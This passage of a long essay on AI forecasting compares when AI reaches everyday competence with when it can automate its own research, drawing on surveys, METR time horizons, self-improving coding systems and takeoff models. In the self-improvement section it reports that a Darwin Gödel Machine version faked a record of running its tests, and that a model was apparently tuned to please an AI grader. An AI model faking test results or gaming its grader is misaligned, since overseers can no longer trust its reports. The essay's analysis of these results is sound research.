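The difference should be close to zero, because jobs are made of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every job. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest edition don't know why the difference is so large, though the definitions and the way they asked the questions may explain some of it. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the two questions also went to different people.

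The 56 years is a rough guide to how much the wording can change an answer, not a measure of how long anything will take. It is several times longer than most people's forecasts of the intermediate period. Comparing shop work with AI research is safer, because Grace and colleagues worded the questions about the two jobs the same way.

The gap between the two dates also depends on the probability used. In the 2023 survey, the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037, ten years apart, while the dates for a 50% chance were 69 years apart.

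### Who answers, and how well they forecast

AI Impacts sent the latest survey to 19,874 email addresses and got replies from about 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Most groups of researchers replied to the 2023 edition at similar rates, which is some reassurance about non-response but not about people who were never invited. The survey probably underrepresents the people closest to automated AI research, because AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six academic venues, where the leading AI companies now publish less. The replies also dated from December 2024, almost two years before publication.

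The dates have been unstable. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that this group's date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. Then, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date in the AI Impacts surveys moved 12 years earlier.

The gaps between dates have also been unstable. The forecast date for every task moved 12 years earlier, while the date for every job moved 48 years earlier.

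Participants in 2016 expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022, which is some evidence that experts predict dates that are too late. If they do this more for computer work than for physical work, then their predicted gap of more than 22 years between shop work and AI research is too long.

### The newest pairs of dates

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned experts, superforecasters (people with good records on short-term predictions) and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

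The same survey defined AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, so both groups left about twenty years between AI that can do a day's programming and AI that can do all professional desk work. An intermediate period would require the opposite order, with broad ability arriving before the ability to program itself. AI research is mostly desk work, so a self-programming AI could arrive at any point in those twenty years.

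The AGI dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone with exactly those views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, so their date for an even chance would be later. The dates are also for when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it first does.

A similar question had already caused confusion. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the Institute's expert panel, a reader describes how an early report presented experts' forecasts of other panelists' answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best match for AI in 2030, but an expert could predict that and still give the rapid scenario a 5% chance. The Institute corrected the wording.

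The interval is shorter on the forecasting website Metaculus, which on 26 July 2026 listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", just over four years later. The first requires a single system that can do well on several written tests and an old video game. The second adds harder tests of conversation and programming, and a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions. Neither requires the system to do AI research. The four years are mostly a forecast of how long robotics and reliability will take to catch up with performance on written tests. That is closer to the time AI needs to reach everyday competence than to the time between reaching it and being able to improve its own software.

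In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI and self-improvement in the same survey. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, and recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can continue the process with little human intervention. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results:

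| | AGI | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Exists already | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 21.4% |
| Total | 46.6% | 47.6% |

The totals differ by one person out of 103 participants. As a group, these researchers saw no gap between the two milestones, though individuals may have, with some putting AGI first and others self-improvement. The definition of self-improvement also requires much less than self-programming AI does. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also reports that more than half thought AGI would need a technological breakthrough, which is odd given that almost half expected it within two years or thought it already existed.

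### What AI researchers said in interviews

Interviews are less useful for dates but better for explaining the reasoning behind them. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen found substantial disagreement about when AI would automate all of a researcher's tasks. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They had invited 182, some through personal contacts, so the sample was far from random.

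Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI gets good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research projects. One researcher at a leading AI company said a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. Everyday competence isn't a stage on this path. If these researchers are right, whether AI is broadly capable for a time before it can improve its own software depends on how quickly it learns everything else.

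Fifteen interviewees separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable ones. This skill is particularly hard for models because they tend to learn what is typical. That difficulty is the best reason in the interviews to expect a long period in which AI does most of the programming while people still choose the direction.

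The company researcher who was optimistic about coding also saw a threshold at the point where a model can judge its own answers. After that, the researcher argued, progress no longer has to wait for people. This threshold resembles Hall's for unlimited learning but is easier to test, because researchers can check whether a model ranks answers correctly.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had repeatedly seen sceptical arguments fail. More sceptical participants replied that companies have an incentive to impress investors. Both could help explain the difference, but the interviews can't show which matters more.

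Formal forecasts are similarly divided. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), experts and superforecasters in August 2025 gave an 8–20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be right if such an AI were slow or short of computing power, but most people who expect an AI like that would expect much faster growth to follow.

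People outside the companies may also learn late that the period has ended. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, most often because releasing them would help competitors. Only a fifth expected a public release.

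## Programming ability arrives before everyday competence, 2021–2026

By late 2026 the best AI systems could finish many programming tasks that take a skilled person several days. But they had recently failed most office tasks lasting an hour or two, and robots were further behind. Hall had expected AI secretaries and truck drivers to arrive before AI programmers.

### From single functions to whole projects

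In 2021 OpenAI tested Codex, a language model it had trained on public code, on 164 short programming problems. Each problem described a single function, and a program checked the answer by running tests on it. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, at least one answer passed the tests for 70.2% of the problems. GPT-3, the general language model that Codex was based on, solved none.

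In 2023 Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues built SWE-bench from 2,294 real problems that users had reported in twelve open-source projects. The AI receives the report and the project's whole code, and must fix the fault so that the project's tests pass. The best model in the original trial, Claude 2, fixed about 2%. Two years later the leading models fixed around 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked.

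OpenAI helped make that subset but abandoned it as a measure of coding ability in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so high scores could partly reflect memory. These flaws make small differences between the top models nearly meaningless. They cast much less doubt on the rise from 2%, because faulty tests lower scores and models have made similar progress on tasks that METR keeps private.

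### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI then gets six separate attempts at every task. METR fits a curve to the results, with success becoming less likely as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50% or 80%. One way to write such a curve is

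chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. The ten minutes is only an illustration of how much a horizon depends on the reliability someone needs.

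A 16-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the tasks, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not the odds for each one. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
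| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The top four values date from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of fourteen models on a larger set of tasks. The re-estimate raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR (2026) then corrected a mistake in the calculation, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It warned that choices about how to measure horizons were starting to matter more because models could do so many of the tasks. By May it was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

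METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January figures give a doubling time of 89 days, measured from 2024. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

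Some of the early progress was probably easier than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. But the fast growth continued after models had passed that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart, and their horizons differ by 2.4 doublings, or one doubling every 3.7 months.

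METR's tasks are also much tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result. The people METR timed were new to each project. Someone who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster, so an eight-hour METR task could take an experienced employee less than an hour.

This partly explains why the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found much shorter task lengths in data from inside the companies than METR's chart implies. AI succeeded 80% of the time on real internal tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. So "a week of programming" should mean a week of well-specified work for a newcomer, which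 is impressive but far less than an AI researcher does in a week.

### Expense claims

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 computer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One of them, sorting out an expense claim, is a good example of everyday competence at a desk. The AI has to read the company's rules, find the right amounts among receipts, emails and bank records, and deal with a new email that arrives halfway through. It also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it before submitting the form.

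| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

The partial score counts individual checkpoints, about 27 per task. An AI that passed each checkpoint 94% of the time, with errors spread randomly, would also complete about a fifth of the tasks, but its partial score would be about 94%. The actual score of 54.8% suggests that the AI fails long runs of checkpoints rather than an occasional one. An attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $72, or roughly $350 for each task it fully completes.

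The leading models complete 79–83% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, which take people about two minutes each. On the new tasks that take under 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24%, and no model in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. Their 50% horizon for this kind of work must therefore be well below 45 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. The differences in scoring are too small to explain that gap. Some models released since these tests will probably do better.

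The models could click the right buttons and write code, but they failed because they forgot conditions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Less than 7% of their effort went to correcting mistakes. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, file operations and direct connections to software instead of the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) encourages this by letting an AI type commands as well as use the screen, so its scores are hard to compare with the official ones.

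METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides an earlier, rough measure of how far errands lag behind programming. Horizons for computer use were about 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but growing at a similar rate. If both double every four months, computer use is about two years behind. METR cautioned that the data outside software were less robust. Robots are generally expected to take much longer than two years.

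### Kitchens

No measure of household robots is as good as those for software. The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge came closest, with fifty household tasks in a simulated home. The winning entry scored 26%, including credit for tasks it only partly finished. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot, and planned to have remote human operators guide it through chores it hadn't learned.

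Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these are not very useful yet, as Cotra and Lee both accept in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks walking and dancing are fairly easy for a robot because they are mostly physics, while picking something up without crushing it is much harder.

Driving is the main exception. Lee considers Waymo's self-driving technology basically finished, though he expects the company will take years to build enough cars and get permission to run them. Hall's truck drivers therefore exist in some form, but a self-driving car can't do any other everyday task.

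### Why programming came first

Programmers have published a great deal of their work. OpenAI trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of code in a single programming language, Python, which people had written for their own purposes and put online. Much of it came with comments and corrections. Nobody has a similar archive of physical skills, such as how hard to grip an egg, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack the sensors to record one.

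Code is also unusually easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. For a programming task, the check can be a set of tests that runs in seconds. If each attempt takes ten seconds to test, one computer can test 1,000 attempts in under three hours, and a hundred computers can do it in under two minutes. One robot would need about a week of continuous work to attempt a ten-minute household chore 1,000 times, and someone would have to reset the room after each attempt.

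Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. This fits the results on expense claims. It is much harder to write a test that shows whether an assistant should have stopped to ask a question than one that shows whether a program runs.

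Demand for programming was also strong, especially within AI companies. A developer can use a model that writes code as soon as it works, without finding a buyer or building a robot. By 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI wrote most of the company's code.

This order also fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is much easier for machines than seeing and moving. Programming, like chess, is mostly reasoning, so machines should be able to program before they can do housework.

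But the paradox can't be the whole explanation. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet ten years later Hall could still fairly call AI particularly bad at programming. Steinberg had correctly objected that a useful request for a program assumes a great deal of knowledge about the world, but language models learned much of that knowledge from text. Hall missed the possibility that a model could learn what a payroll program is for without becoming able to run an office.

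### Programs that improve programs

Several research groups have used this ability to build systems that repeatedly edit code and keep the changes that help. The systems differ in which parts of the process they leave to people.

| System | What it could change | What people fixed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP (2023) | The program that asks a language model for better code | The model and the scoring | From 21% to 75% on a kind of logic puzzle |
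| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | A coding assistant's own tools and methods | The model, the tests and the rules for choosing which version to edit next | From 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Sections of code that people had marked | The models, the goal and the scoring | A 1% cut in the training time of Google's Gemini models |

Eric Zelikman and colleagues started STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, with a simple "improver" that asks a language model for several better versions of a program, scores them and keeps the best. They then had the improver work on its own code. With GPT-4 it devised more elaborate search methods and also got better at other problems, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 it got worse. This is an actual threshold of the kind Hall could only guess at, although it applies to one narrow form of self-improvement.

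The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, keeps an archive of every working version of a coding assistant. It picks a version, has it propose and write a change to its own code, tests the result and adds it to the archive if it works. A version that scores badly can still lead to a good one. Over 80 rounds, the assistant gave itself better tools for editing files and learned to produce several solutions and choose between them. It also sometimes cheated, as when one version faked a record of having run its tests.

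The Darwin Gödel Machine made these large gains without changing its language model, but new models built by people raised scores on the same kind of test even more. Within months of the paper, the best models reached around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50% for the Darwin Gödel Machine with its older model. A self-programming AI would also have to be able to build better models.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster. This cut total training time by 1%, or about a day on a three-month run. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can score each attempt.

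Two later systems put more of the process under the AI's control, though people still decided what counted as better in both. Wenyi Wang and colleagues noticed that the best-scoring version of an assistant often doesn't produce the best descendants, so their Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) judges each version by how well its descendants do. *Hyperagents* (2026), from a group that includes Zhang, describes a system that can rewrite the procedure that generates its changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed.

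AI still seems to be weak at that decision. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described a similar problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He thought it was very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly. If such a system were left to improve itself, it might mostly get better at earning high ratings from its grader.

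AI can still help a great deal as an assistant. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a bigger part at Anthropic.

### Learning on the job

A language model loses a correction when the session ends, unless someone writes it down and supplies it again. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving software, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this was one of the main reasons he thought AGI was about a decade away. He also thought that models were not intelligent enough or good enough at using computers.

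His estimate drew on his time at Tesla. He called progress there a "march of nines", in which raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as raising it from 99% to 99.9%. Tesla had gained perhaps two or three nines in his five years. At that pace, turning a demonstration that works 90% of the time into a product that works 99.999% of the time would take seven to ten years.

He had also just written nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot from scratch, and had found AI assistants little help. They kept misreading his code because it was unconventional. That evidence was soon out of date. In March 2026 he left an AI to run experiments on nanochat's training for about two days, and it found around twenty improvements that together cut by 11% the training time needed to match an older model. The AI was trying to improve a score it could measure after every experiment,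 so the result counts against his doubts about programming more than his point about learning.

One reply is that AI can keep notes and reread a project's whole history in minutes, which no employee could do. But notes are a poor substitute for some kinds of learning. An engineer who spends two months with an unfamiliar instrument develops new concepts and can see at once what a proposed change would do. Her notebook would lack most of that understanding, and a reader would still have to do much of the same thinking.

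Another reply is that companies can train the lessons into the next model. Cotra makes this argument about the undocumented know-how of chip factories. She expects companies to train AI on that knowledge directly if it is profitable, and she expects AI to get much better at learning by trial and error. Training would give every copy of the model a lesson at once, but this might take months. Training suits jobs that are the same in thousands of places better than jobs that depend on the habits of a single office.

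Growth in time horizons doesn't settle the argument, because METR compares AI with people who are new to the task. Horizons could keep doubling even if AI never got better at a job with experience.

If learning on the job stays difficult for AI, it could delay everyday competence longer than it delays self-programming. An AI company can record its experiments, write down its methods and train its next model on both, which most small offices can't do. So this difficulty is a good reason to expect both milestones later, but a weak reason to expect a long intermediate period.

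### Living without human hands

Cotra and Lee disagree about a much later milestone, a population of AIs that could sustain itself and grow if every human died. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate is 50 years.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what is wrong with today's robots. Cotra suspects that software is the bigger problem, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing robot bodies useful fairly quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate as well. Human hands have a huge number of touch sensors and can heal, and a human body can work for decades. A robot prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

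His favourite example is a delivery robot that is little more than a box on wheels. Six years earlier he had seen these robots working well on a university campus, and he wrote that they were about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He knows of no missing invention that would explain this, and he suspects the causes are reliability, maintenance and thin profits.

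If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, they will have built a million within seven years, which is inside Cotra's ten, and 100 million in a little over 13. The number in service depends heavily on how long each robot lasts. If each one worked for only a week before being scrapped, a factory making ten million a year would keep fewer than 200,000 in service.

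Lee also expects simpler machines to delay humanoid ones. A robot bolted to a factory floor can do most of a job cheaply if a person brings it the parts. He thinks companies will automate 95–99% of many jobs this way and hire people for the rest, which would leave little demand for a machine that can do everything. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

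Lee and Cotra disagree less about a weaker milestone, when AI could run a society by instructing people who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee accepts that this could come a decade or more before robots could replace those people. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks a few thousand could plausibly be enough, alongside millions of robots.

Cotra also sees a route that doesn't depend on humanoid robots. AI far more intelligent than people might invent something else, such as tiny machines based partly on biology. Lee agrees that clever enough AI would probably find a way eventually, but thinks it could take decades. The speed of AI research therefore matters even when forecasting manual work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote in November that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration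 compounds. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports her view that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Lee and Cotra mostly agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Both would look at how many humanoid robots companies make. Lee would also follow the robots' cost and how easy they are to repair, while Cotra would follow the quality of their hands and how many people it takes to keep the current AI population running. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

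### Whether the period has begun

If everyday competence covers only mental tasks, the intermediate period may have begun in the past few years. AI can hold a conversation, explain a letter, fill in a form and complete most computer tasks that take a couple of minutes, while people still direct AI research. This dating assumes that those tasks represent the ordinary range of mental ability.

That reading is generous, though. Most employers would not consider an adult competent if they could finish only a fifth of their longer errands and forgot every correction overnight. On a stricter reading, the period hasn't started. If errands on a computer lag about two years behind programming, the period will start only if AI research takes longer than that to automate. The best reason to think it might is that ideas are hard to judge.

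If broad capability includes physical tasks, the period is much less likely to occur at all. Lee's 50 years is too long for this purpose, because a household robot doesn't have to be self-sufficient. Its owner can send it away for repair. But it would still need good hands and the ability to work in homes its makers had never seen. The period would occur only if robots learned to clear a table and cook in an unfamiliar kitchen before AI learned to choose its own experiments.

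## Models that give the length in years, 2023–2026

Two families of models give an interval in years. Tom Davidson's 2023 model treats AI progress as growth in computing power and software efficiency. The models from the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, estimate how much research is needed to get from one level of AI ability to the next. Neither starts the interval when AI becomes competent at everyday tasks, so their intervals overlap with the intermediate period but don't match it.

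### From 20% of tasks to all of them

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson measures the interval from when AI can "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can readily automate 100%. He counts a task as one AI can readily automate if doing so would be profitable and organisations that made it a priority could make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run copies of the AI in place of everyone who does the tasks.

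He admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Workers earn about half of the world's yearly output of $100 trillion, so a fifth of their work is worth about $10 trillion a year.

Davidson measures progress in effective compute, and splits the computing power in it into price and spending:

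effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

If software becomes ten times more efficient, one calculation does the work of ten. He assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 methods, and that better software only reduces the amount needed.

His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them, though he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. One argument for a small gap is that human brains have only about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains. Training a model three times larger on three times as much data takes only about ten times the computing power. An argument for a large gap is that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the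 mental work people did in 1700, mostly on farms, with methods that are useless for the rest. AI could similarly do 20% of today's work with methods that don't extend to the other 80%.

The following example shows how long it takes to cross a 10,000-fold gap, or four factors of ten. In the last column, the growth rate doubles after each factor of ten.

| Part of the gap | Effective compute grows 3.2-fold a year | Grows 10-fold a year | Growth speeds up |
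|---|---|---|---|
| First factor of ten | 2 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Second | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Third | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Fourth | 2 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| Total | 8 years | 4 years | 3.75 years |

Growth that starts slowly and speeds up crosses the gap slightly sooner than steady tenfold growth, but the first factor of ten takes more than half of the time.

Davidson's simplest model, which leaves out help from AI, also gives eight years. A more careful model of human research adds bottlenecks and gives about 12 years. When he includes help from AI, the estimate falls to about five.

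Partial automation speeds up research. Suppose ten researchers divide their time equally between ten tasks, and AI takes over four of them at almost no cost. The researchers can now put all their time into the other six, so the work goes 10/6, or about 1.7, times as fast. Davidson guessed that AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast when AI does 20% of its tasks and 1.8 times as fast when AI does 40%. Faster research increases effective compute sooner, which lets AI take over more tasks. In the full model, AI also speeds up chip design and makes the economy richer, which pays for larger training runs.

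Davidson then ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median fell to about three years, partly because the gap can't be larger than the distance between current AI and human-level AI. For each probability, the table gives the number of years within which the interval ends, both in the model and in Davidson's own estimates, which adjust for what the model leaves out.

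| Chance of ending within this time | All cognitive tasks, model | All cognitive tasks, Davidson | Software and hardware research, model | Software and hardware research, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years | 4.3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years | 9.6 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years | 14.6 years | 25 years |

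Davidson's own range is wider in both directions. The model leaves out sudden jumps in ability, which would shorten the interval, and delays in training and deploying AI, which would lengthen it.

Research takes longer to automate than the whole economy in the model, although Davidson thought research would be easier to automate, because the two intervals start at different points. The interval for the economy starts when AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks. In some runs, AI has already taken over most AI research by then, so this interval leaves out most of the work of automating research. In those runs, self-programming AI arrives very early compared with broad usefulness, which leaves little or no time for an intermediate period.

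Davidson's model would give shorter intervals today. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and software have both improved faster than he expected, and updating his model moves its date for human-level AI from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In his model, making AI easier to build also shortens the interval. When he assumed that human-level AI was 100,000 times easier to train, the probability of an interval under three years rose from about 50% to 70%.

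### Newman's doubts about the handover

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, found Davidson's views mostly compatible with his own but expected slower progress. He gave no number of years. His main doubt was about what happens while people and AI share the research.

The ten-task example assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining ones. Newman thought these might be the most sophisticated tasks, which only senior researchers can do. If nobody from the four automated tasks could help with the other six, there would be no speed-up, instead of a 1.7-fold one. He also worried that people who no longer did the routine work would gradually lose the understanding they needed to direct it.

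Newman expected training data to slow progress too, particularly near human level, where text written by people becomes less useful. Davidson's model leaves out data. Newman first thought it also left out the computing power used for training, but he withdrew the claim after a reader pointed out that this computing power is the model's most important variable.

His doubts about reassigning people apply to the intermediate period, because the difficulty disappears once AI does all the research. That difficulty could delay self-programming AI by years without changing how fast it improves afterwards.

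### Human years and calendar months

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted to write a concrete scenario they considered realistic. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* called it the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated what would happen after AI could do the job of the best programmer at an AI company. They assumed AI would reach that level in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training would not grow afterwards. They estimated how long people would take to reach each further milestone without AI's help, and how much AI would speed them up.

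| Milestone | Human work needed to reach the next one | Speed-up of software research | Calendar time to the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best programmer's job | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years | 5 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the best AI researcher's job | 19 years | 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best researcher | 95 years | 250 times | 0.16 years |
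| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task | – | 2,000 times | – |

All the times are medians. The coder and the researcher also have to work 30 times as fast as the best person, and the company must be able to run 30 copies for every human researcher it employs.

In the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, four years of human work takes a few months because AI speeds it up. The speed-up rises from 5 times at the start to 25 times at the end. Kokotajlo and Lifland model this rise as exponential, so the speed-up grows by the same percentage over each year's worth of human work.

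| Year's worth of human work | Speed-up during it | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 to 7.5 | 60 days |
| Second | 7.5 to 11 | 40 days |
| Third | 11 to 17 | 27 days |
| Fourth | 17 to 25 | 18 days |
| Total | | 145 days |

The estimated time from the first superhuman coder to an AI that can also do the researcher's job is 0.4 years. The simulation gives a median of 0.3 years because it includes the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do that job. Four professional forecasters who were consulted gave a longer estimate of 0.55 years.

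The result depends entirely on three guesses: the four years, the 5 and the 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the four years by considering what the coder might lack. If it needed only new practice tasks, they thought people could build those in about two years. If the training also took much more computing power, or if the obstacle was scientific, they guessed about five years.

For the speed-up of 5, they reasoned that coding would go about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Faster coding would let a company give all its computing power to one team at a time, run smaller experiments and catch errors before they wasted computing time. They multiplied their guesses for these and other effects to get 5.8, then lowered it to 5.

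When they used the same method for the superhuman researcher, they got 417. They thought this was too high and chose 25, because two estimates based on surveys gave 24 and 26. But one figure came from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, and another from eight friends of theirs who were current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since the method's result was about 17 times the value they chose, it is also weak support for the 5 they gave the previous milestone.

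Errors in the speed-ups directly change the estimated time. If the true speed-ups were 2 and 10, the step would take a year instead of five months. Reaching the same point would take almost ten years if the speed-up were close to 1 and the distance were ten human years, the top of the range given as likely.

### A slower model with three stages

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced the two models behind *AI 2027* with one that covers both the date of automated coding and what follows. The new model divides progress into three stages.

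During the first stage, AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers and do as much work as they would without AI. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder because it doesn't require AI to be 30 times faster than the best person.

The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all of AI research. To get there, AI has to match the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves.

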